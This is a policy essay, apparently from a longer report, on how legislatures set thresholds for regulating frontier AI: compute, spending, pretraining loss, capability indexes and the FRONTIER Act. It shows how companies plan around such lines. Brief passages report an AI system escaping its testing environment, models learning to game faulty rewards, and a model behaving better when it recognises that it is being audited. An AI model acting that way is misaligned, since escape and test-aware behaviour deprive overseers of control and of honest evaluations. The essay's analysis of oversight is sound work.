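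Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions, with duties that vary by size. Regulators approve medicines one by one because a maker's later actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory. At a bank, however, a failure in internal processes can quickly make a safe product risky. The bank comparison suits models that run on the developer's own servers, but a model with public weights is more like a medicine.

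Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on relevant AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Legislators could choose another figure, count only spending on compute, or require both high spending and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any such trigger to need fewer updates than a model threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their products. They estimate that between five and ten American companies are at the frontier.

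The dollar figure is precise, but the research is described only vaguely, as aiming at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Much the same comparison makes AGI hard to define. The vagueness matters less here because officials would have to judge only what a company is trying to build, not whether it has succeeded.

Once the law applies, covering the whole company helps avoid disputes about what counts as a "new model". Developers constantly retrain, combine and extend their models, so a duty to report on each new one could cause such disputes. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in all its systems, and disclose major decisions between reports. Officials could ask for evidence without first deciding which model is dangerous.

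A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to disregard such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are much less confident about small developers with dangerous models. If dangerous abilities spread widely, models far behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. A separate law for companies might work while only a manageable number of them produced such models. Once there were too many, governments could restrict who may own or use powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend massive investment in protecting infrastructure, and admit that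 on regulation "we do not have any very good answer". They add that the largest developers would still need oversight in such a world. That is true, but this oversight would not cover Cedar's developer, so their proposal has the same gap as the sequence of triggers.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model. Those with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a federally licensed organisation to check that the framework was adequate and that they followed it. For three years,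 states could not regulate the development of AI models.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft does too little. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes a critical statement from a commission of House Democrats.

The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and Trahan then developed one part of the draft into a separate bill. They introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. In a statement from Obernolte's office, cosponsor Erin Houchin mentioned an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, apparently a reference to OpenAI's agents.

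The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it. It counts affiliated companies' revenue and spending as part of a developer's own, which makes it harder to avoid duties by splitting up a company.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
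| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the government; hire an auditor each year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

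If, over three years, Alder's developer had revenue of $2 billion and spent $6 billion on AI, it would be in the middle tier. An auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, which would have to meet federal minimum requirements. The company would not need a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions were good enough unless it reached the top tier.

The bill uses compute to decide who is covered and company size to set how heavy their duties are. Capability matters mainly through the frameworks, in which large developers must explain how they judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Behaviour matters more than capability. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so Alder's escape would probably qualify. After an incident, officials could order an extra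 assessment of a very large developer. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict it, whatever the size of its developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan described a trigger that combines compute and spending, and the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers resemble it. But a company that spent $20 billion and kept every model below 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under the bill, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover it. A company that trained a model above that threshold and spent $20 billion, but sold almost nothing, would stay in the bill's lowest tier. It would not have to report regularly on risks from internal use, even if it never released its most dangerous models.

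The bill also makes omissions hard to correct. It requires an official at the Commerce Department to review the thresholds at least every two years, considering more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official may only raise it. States could not easily fill the gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers to report safety incidents. As worded, this restriction applies to any AI model, not only those above 10²⁶. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill no longer includes the three-year limit that was in the June draft.

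Neither text is law. The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the eleven AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

### Cost, proxies and discretion

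A system with several triggers costs more than compute accounting alone, but it can cost less than placing the heaviest duties on everyone above a compute threshold. Suppose close monitoring costs $10 million a year per model. Monitoring all 20 models above the threshold would cost $200 million. If officials first tested all 20 for $40 million and then monitored only the six with dangerous abilities, the total would be $100 million.

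A shortage of evaluators may be harder to overcome than a shortage of money. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by delaying the top tier's assessments until a year after the government licenses the first organisation that has capacity to take on a client. Until then, the largest developers would face much the same checks as the middle tier.

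Spending is also a proxy, since a billion dollars may pay for a dangerous model, a failed project or high salaries, and a clever team may build a dangerous model for far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that all such triggers are proxies and defend theirs as more stable and easier to check. The FRONTIER Act's version also has the flaw of counting money spent on security and evaluation. A company that spent $950 million on training and $40 million on safety tests could reach the $1 billion threshold by spending another $10 million on tests. Congress could exclude safety spending, but companies would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

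The objection about discretion is harder to answer. The FRONTIER Act uses numbers to determine who is covered, but the organisations that assess the largest developers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable experts could disagree widely about both. The Secretary must also judge whether a catastrophe is imminent. Schauer's worry about officials who favour some companies and punish others therefore applies to the most important decisions in the bill.

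Defenders can reply that the numerical lines at least limit who is exposed to this discretion, and that the bill restricts how officials use it. A final emergency order requires written reasons, lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and can be challenged in court. Provisional orders have weaker safeguards. The company can demand a hearing where the Secretary has to justify the order, but the department itself conducts the hearing. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaced it, so a company might have to withdraw a model for up to 45 days on the department's judgment alone.

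## Whether capability lines fall in the right place and stay there

The FRONTIER Act and the state laws of California, New York and Illinois all assume that the most advanced models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used less than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He explained that in recent years, better algorithms have improved models more than extra compute has.

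The state laws may still apply to Anthropic, because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more computation to train. In California, a company that has trained a single model above the line is a frontier developer, but its duties to publish reports and notify officials of incidents concern only models above the line. Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and four with 6 × 10²⁵. It must publish a report when it releases the largest model, but not when it releases the other four, even if one of them is nearly as capable. If a rival trains only models of the smaller size, the law does not apply to it.

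According to the same thread, a co-founder of Anthropic clarified that the company's figure of under 10²⁶ operations includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. The figure may still leave out other computation. California's count, unlike the EU's, does not mention the operations a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. A model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 5 × 10²⁵ to generate its training data would be above 10²⁶ under the EU's method, but probably not under California's.

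*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic has called for a line of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June 2026. This would match the EU's figure and bring many of the missing models back under state law, at least for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. If they cut it sixfold every year, that will happen in 15 months. Kaplan himself thinks that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

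### A limit on pretraining loss

Kaplan disclosed the compute figures while arguing about a different measure, pretraining loss. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use this loss to compare their models and in shared safety standards. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the token that came next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and developers average this over the test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, while a probability of 0.6 would give a loss of 0.51. Perplexity is the same measure expressed as *e* raised to the power of the loss.

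Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. They would therefore stop when a model's capability reached the limit, even if the model had behaved well, and resume once oversight had improved enough.

Loss has some advantages for this purpose because it summarises broad ability in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as most benchmark scores. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model may start to become dangerous. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they are not tied to tests that officials could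 act on, they miss advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

Kaplan's main objection concerns advances outside pretraining. He compared the losses OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 both report his figures. The table adds two hypothetical limits, one that stops models with a loss below 0.89 and one for those with a capability score above 140.

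| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Loss limit of 0.89 | Capability limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Passes | Passes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Passes | Stopped |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Passes | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Passes |

The two limits agree only about GPT-4o. Judged by the capability scores, the loss limit wrongly stops GPT-4.5 and wrongly lets o1 and o3 through. Moving the loss limit would not fix this, because a limit loose enough to pass GPT-4.5 would also pass the other three, and one strict enough to stop o1 would stop all four. A legislature would have to use a different measure.

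OpenAI made o1 and o3 more capable mainly through reinforcement learning, and the loss does not reflect those gains. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A regulator could therefore reasonably examine a model because its loss is very low, but could not reasonably exempt one because its loss is high.

Kaplan's examples are from 2024 and 2025, and his company's figures for 2026 fit his argument less well. 机器之心 reports the loss and capability score of seven recent Anthropic models, from Fable 5 in June to an unreleased model in November. The loss falls from 0.250 to 0.225 while the capability score rises from 169.9 to 186.3. Anthropic measures loss on its own text, so these losses are not comparable with OpenAI's. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs of models, the one with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is an internal model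 from August, which scored slightly below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. A limit on loss would therefore have sorted these models almost as well as a limit on capability.

Loss therefore seems to track capability well when companies are improving pretraining, and badly when they improve their models mainly in other ways. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss was much the same for GPT-4, from 2023, as for GPT-5.2 almost three years later. A binding limit on loss would bring back the conditions in which loss tracks capability badly, because it would stop progress in pretraining without restricting reinforcement learning. The good fit between loss and capability in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how well loss would work as a limit.

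### Pushing effort into reinforcement learning

Kaplan also fears that a loss limit would make models less safe, because companies might respond by training smaller base models and then applying much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to score points instead of doing what its users want. Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

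Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. Automated auditors scored each model for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. According to 机器之心, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67. If stronger pretraining makes a model easier to align, limiting pretraining could be counterproductive.

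Four models from one company are a small sample, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the auditors than it would for customers. The comparison also did not include the case Kaplan worries about, a small base model with unusually heavy reinforcement learning.

A danger on the other side is that developers will have less written reasoning to check for bad intentions. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without doing so. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. The evidence does not settle which danger is greater, but it does show that judging a limit on one stage of training requires asking what companies would do in the others.

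### An imperfect limit that might still help

Companies could also make their models' loss higher than it needs to be. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a deliberately silly example. Suppose a developer builds an excellent model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, so is its average loss. The model would meet any minimum loss requirement, although the missing letter would hardly reduce its usefulness.

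An auditor would notice the missing Z at once, but other changes would be harder to judge. A developer might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at a time, or to change how it divides text into tokens. Kaplan adds that a worse loss costs a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a lower score for general capability, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests.

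Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a simple version of the limit, under which companies would not train models with lower loss for at least the next few months. They expect auditors to catch the worst gaming and developers to improve the standard over time. They argue that advances outside pretraining would make the limit incomplete, but not harmful unless it displaced something better. They are more worried about discoveries that companies would make but not use during the pause. Those discoveries could produce a sudden jump in capability if the limit later ended or one company broke it, and thieves could steal them in the meantime. They would also prefer to limit research on better algorithms.

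This argument works better for a voluntary pause than for a law. A few companies that want a pause to succeed can agree to close a loophole within days, but a company that wants to escape a law will defend the loophole in court, and judges may well side with it if its model complies with the law's wording.

Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI use the term "governance misspecification" for a legal proxy that stops tracking its purpose, by analogy with AI systems that pursue a badly specified goal. Pachocki and Kaplan both want to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight. Loss is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for the danger of unsupervised self-improvement. The capability scores in the table are therefore a closer proxy for that danger than loss is, but not a ground truth for judging loss.

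### Measuring capability directly

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but also measure a model's general capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. General capability is the most developed of these measures, but it also has problems.

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*. The formula is

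score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit below scores 27%, and one two units above scores 88%. Statisticians work backwards from many models' results on many benchmarks to the values of *C*, *D* and α that fit best.

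The formula also shows how benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. A model five units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 99.3%, and one eight units above scores 99.97%. Both will usually answer every question correctly on a 100-question test, although the three units between them are the same difference that separates a model scoring 27% from one scoring 88%. If a legal threshold lies in that range, the test cannot show whether a model is above or below it.

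Harder tests take more work to build. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Testers usually have to pay people to do a task to find out how long it takes. If three people each do 50 tasks, the work takes 150 hours when each task lasts an hour. When each lasts 27 hours, it takes 4,050 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

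Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection, that no existing measure of AI capability has a true scale. A rise of ten degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming from any starting temperature, but ten points on a capability index may not always represent the same improvement, because the size of the steps depends on the curve the statisticians chose. Lewis compares the index to IQ, which ranks people reasonably well but does not show how much cleverer one person is than another.

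A legal line needs only a ranking of models, so this objection damages it less than it might seem to. An official needs to know whether a model is above the limit, not by how much, and Lewis accepts that higher scores usually indicate better models. His objection is more serious for laws with several tiers. For example, if OpenAI's leaders got the agreement they want to limit each step up in intelligence, nobody could show that the steps were equal. The objection also weakens claims about how fast a model is approaching a line.

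Even a ranking needs a fixed point, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has no permanent one. GPT-5 originally scored 2.7 on it, then 150 after the index's makers changed the scale. A statute with a limit of 100 on the index would have exempted GPT-5 under the old scale and covered it under the new one. The makers also estimate all the scores together, so adding a benchmark can shift the score of an unchanged model. A legislature could avoid this by writing a particular version of the index into the law, but that version would become outdated.

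The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, the best estimate would put the model below it, but the true score could be above. The interval is almost seven points wide, slightly more than the difference between o1 and o3 on Anthropic's version of the index. A law would have to specify whether a model counts as above the limit when its interval includes the limit, and for those models that choice could matter more than where the limit is set.

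Despite these problems, direct measurement would have avoided the worst mistake in the comparison of OpenAI's models, because it would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5 whatever exact scale it used. A regulator that can run good tests has reason to prefer them to loss or compute, at least for decisions made after a first selection.

### Compute spent after training

A capability score also depends on how much computation the testers allow. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of computer system in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, a gang that makes 50 of them has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting in at least once, but testers who allow only one attempt will report that the model nearly always fails. The model's training compute and pretraining loss are the same in both cases, because nobody has retrained it.

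A model can use inference, the computation done when it is run, to make repeated attempts at a task or to reason for longer before it answers. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that capability comes from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the British code of practice, and found that none imposes a duty based on inference. He argues that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts. The ratio must vary a great deal between tasks, because repeated attempts help most when the user can recognise a success and much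 less when a wrong answer looks as plausible as a right one.

Lawmakers could not just add inference compute to the training total, because customers decide how long to run a model after its release, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it unobserved. A limit on inference would have to apply to the companies that host models, and it would not provide the advance notice that makes training compute attractive as a trigger. Ansari would keep training compute as a first screen and add monitoring of models in use.

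A simpler remedy for capability tests is for the law or the regulator to specify the budget. If a company must report how often its model succeeds with $10, $1,000 and $100,000 of computation per task, officials can see how quickly success rises with spending and set the line at what a plausible attacker could afford.

### How lines age

A line that is in the right place today will be in the wrong place later, and its drafting determines whether it then covers too many models or too few. The Senate's version of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have come to cover too many, because a model had to meet only the 10²⁶ threshold or match the expected performance of a 10²⁶ model from 2024. The final version would have come to cover too few, because a model had to meet both the 10²⁶ threshold and a $100 million cost requirement.

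Suppose that 10²⁶ operations cost $120 million in 2024, that the price of compute halves every two years, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold every year. By 2028, 10²⁶ operations cost $30 million, and a developer can match a 2024 model with 1/81 of the compute. If a company then trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $60 million, the Senate's version covers it but the final version does not, even though the model is far more capable than anything the bill was written to control.

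A second company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations for $600,000. Better algorithms make it as capable as a 2024 model trained with 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the Senate's version covers it too. By then hundreds of small companies might be able to afford such a model. The wide coverage would be justified if a model of that level could still help somebody make a biological weapon, but most of the resulting paperwork would be wasted if people had learned to defend against the abilities of 2024 models.

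The final version would also have been hard to repair because a model had to meet both the compute and the cost thresholds to be covered. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but as *Legal Considerations* points out, only a new statute could have changed the cost threshold. At the 2028 price, $100 million buys 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵, or even to zero, would not have covered any more models, because every model below 3.3 × 10²⁶ would still have fallen below the cost threshold.

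The American limits on supercomputer exports in the 1990s repeatedly became too broad as ordinary computers grew fast enough to exceed them. In 1996, the limit for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included Russia and China was 7,000 million theoretical operations per second. In January 2001, the government announced a limit of 85,000 million, about twelve times as high.

Manufacturers complained about those limits because they were losing sales, so officials soon learned that the limits were too low. A compute threshold for AI is likely to become too high as algorithms improve, and a company whose models fall below it has no reason to complain. State law did not require Anthropic to disclose that most of its models were below 10²⁶ operations. Regulators who want to notice such errors need information about models below the threshold, such as a one-page notice of compute and test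 results for every model above 10²⁴ operations.

A limit on pretraining loss would become outdated especially quickly at the current pace. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If a legislature set a limit 0.1 below the best current model's loss, developers would reach it in about four and a half years at the old pace, but in less than eight months at the new one.

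Capability indexes also show progress speeding up, though less sharply. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Lewis suggests that part of this speed-up could be illusory, because people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the models. A legislature therefore can't be sure how quickly its threshold is going out of date, which is a reason to decide in advance who may change it.

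### Who may move a line

A legislature can write the threshold into a statute or let an agency set it by regulation. *Legal Considerations* explains that agencies can usually act faster and know more about the technology, while statutes have more democratic legitimacy and are harder to challenge in court. A law can combine the two, with a general definition in the statute and a more exact one in a regulation, much as President Biden's executive order did.

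Regulation is faster than legislation but still slow. A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, respond to the important ones and publish the final rule. This procedure, called notice and comment, often takes more than a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, it falls to about a fifth in 18 months. If an agency proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations because dangerous models needed that much, and the rule took effect 18 months later, similar models would by then need only about 2 × 10²⁴.

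Federal judges used to accept any reasonable interpretation of a vague law by the agency in charge, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024. Suppose Congress imposed duties on "frontier models" without defining them, and the Commerce Department first applied the term to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, then lowered the threshold to 10²⁵. A company with a model between the two figures could sue, and the judge would decide independently what Congress meant.

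Congress could avoid much of this risk by explicitly giving the agency power to choose and change the number, but it would need to be clear about how far that power goes. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of vast economic or political significance. Lowering a threshold that triggers short reports would probably not be that significant, but using the same power to bring hundreds of companies under a licensing system might be.

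The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold more directly, through a delegated act (a kind of secondary legislation) under Article 51(3). The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission must keep the threshold up to date with better algorithms and hardware, which could support a change in either direction. A company could argue for a higher threshold because the largest training runs have grown, while a safety group could cite Kaplan's disclosure and argue for a lower one because leading models need less compute than before.

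In California, no agency can change the threshold. The Department of Technology will start making yearly recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. If the legislature passed a recommended change during 2027, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. METR found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, they will grow about tenfold in the year between the recommendation and the new threshold.

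A faster procedure for lowering a threshold may also let the agency raise it quickly when a powerful company asks. Legislators could let the agency lower the threshold at once but require notice and comment before it raises it. The FRONTIER Act instead lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

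## How companies behave near a line

A threshold can also stop working because companies plan around it. Suppose a developer could train a model slightly above a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The extra performance would be worth $15 million, but crossing the threshold would cost $20 million in audits, reports and delays. The developer would lose $5 million by crossing, so it would stop just below. Economists use the term "notch" for a point where a tiny change in the measured quantity causes a large jump in cost.

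Some developers would cross the line anyway. If crossing costs $20 million and each extra 10²⁵ FLOP is worth $5 million, crossing is worthwhile for any developer that wants to go more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP past the line. The law would then produce a cluster of models just under 10²⁶ FLOP and a gap from there to 1.4 × 10²⁶. The largest developers earn billions of dollars a year, so a $20 million cost would hardly affect them, but a three-month release delay would give them a strong reason to stay below the line.

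A company can avoid regulation by changing its product, for instance by training a smaller model. It can also change the measurement, for instance by leaving some computation out of its count, or change the label, by arguing that its product belongs to a category the law does not cover. Its choice depends on what each option costs. Suppose a developer would lose $15 million by training a smaller model or pay $20 million to comply. A false count would cost $3 million in legal and accounting work and carry a 10% chance of a $50 million fine, so its expected cost of $8 million makes it the cheapest option. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 30%, the expected cost rises to $18 million and the developer trains the smaller model instead. It then reports its computation accurately, but the law still does not cover the model.

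It may be good that companies stay below the line. A speed limit exists to slow drivers down, and a developer that stops short of a dangerous ability has done what lawmakers wanted. Avoidance does harm when a product just below the line is about as dangerous as one just above it, or when the company only pretends to be below it.

### Forty-nine employees

The best measurements of this behaviour come from labour law. A French firm with 50 employees has to set up a works council to represent its staff, create a health and safety committee and share profits with its workers. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated the effect of these laws using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer above.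 The paper calculated the extra labour cost that would produce this pattern.

Garicano and colleagues estimated that the cost of reaching 50 workers was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, the cost jumps at the fiftieth worker from nothing to about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, and a growing firm does best to go straight from 49 employees to about 59. They also found that firms were unusually likely to stay at exactly 49 for two years running: 12% did so, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

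They put the total cost of the regulations at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Neither figure is a good measure of the cost of avoidance. With flexible wages, nearly all of the 1.3% is what firms above the line spend on complying, and the output lost because workers are in the wrong firms is only 0.02% of GDP. Most of the larger figure comes from unemployment. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) explains the same spike mainly by a one-off cost of reaching 50 employees, and estimates that abolishing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. A spike shows that firms dislike a line, but economists need many further assumptions to estimate the cost from it.

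Many of the firms that declared 49 employees may have had more. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compares the sizes that firms declared on their tax returns with sizes recalculated from payroll records. The spike at 49 appears only in the tax returns. The share of firms declaring too few workers rises from about 50% to about 70% at the line. Firms with 50 employees are more likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which careless bookkeeping would not explain.

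Firms can under-report their headcount on the tax form because the number does not affect their tax, so inspectors have little reason to check it. But the declared headcount is often the only public figure, and trade unions use it to find firms that should have a works council. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25% to 60% at 50 declared employees, but hardly changes at 50 actual employees.

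Garicano and colleagues had doubted that false reports could explain much. They argued that workers are hard to hide, and that investment per worker also rises just below the line, as it would if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. But false reports could produce some of that rise too, because a firm with 52 workers that declares 49 appears to invest 6% more per worker than it does. Garicano and colleagues also noted that the official payroll-based count omits almost a quarter of jobs, but Askenazy and colleagues built a fuller count from the underlying records and still found no spike in it. The estimated labour tax could still be right, since it depends mainly on the shortage of larger firms, but the payroll evidence makes it hard to treat the spike as proof that firms stopped growing.

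Compute thresholds resemble the French tax form more than the payroll records, because developers report the figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on these self-reports, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A cloud provider's bill is the closest equivalent to a payroll record. If the bill shows that a developer used 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run took about 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer that reported 7 × 10²⁵ would have to explain the difference. Providers already keep such records, but the records do not cover computers that a developer owns, and if a developer splits a run among several providers, none of them has a record of the whole run.

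Stricter enforcement can lead companies to stay below a threshold by making real changes instead of filing false reports. Chile requires firms with 20 or more female employees to provide childcare, a rule meant to help working mothers. *Men women and capital* (2025) reports strong evidence that manufacturing firms employ only 18 or 19 women to avoid this requirement, and that they did so most in the recent period, when the rules and their enforcement had become tougher.

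### Chips built to fit the rule

American export controls show how a company with excellent engineers can respond to a threshold. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second.

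Within weeks Nvidia announced the A800, which kept the A100's processing power but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. It then did the same with its next, much faster chip, the H100, to make the H800. The H800 had a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but was legal because its connections were slow. Slow connections make it harder to train a large model, since thousands of chips have to keep sharing their results. But the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software designed to work around the slow connections.

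In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the transfer rate from the test, so the test now covered both chips. It also added a limit on processing power per unit of chip area, so that companies could not avoid the restrictions by selling many small, dense chips instead of one large one. A less strict tier of restrictions began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Its memory was faster than the H100's. The new rule did not measure memory speed, which matters greatly when a trained model is answering users.

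Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if companies redesigned chips around the line, she would restrict those chips the next day. Nvidia's H20 went on sale in 2024, and the government did not restrict it until April 2025, under the next administration, when it told Nvidia that the H20 and chips with similar memory or connection speeds now needed a licence.

That summer the government changed its mind and agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, for a 25% share. The H200's score is almost seven times the H20's. In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a rule that licences for chips of that class would be considered case by case.

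Nvidia took about a month to announce its first redesign, and the government didn't respond for a year. Officials could have restricted chips more quickly by letter, but they used that power late and then bargained with it. Ansari adds that even a well-drawn chip threshold leaves gaps, because the controls themselves cannot stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips, renting computers abroad or buying through a third country.

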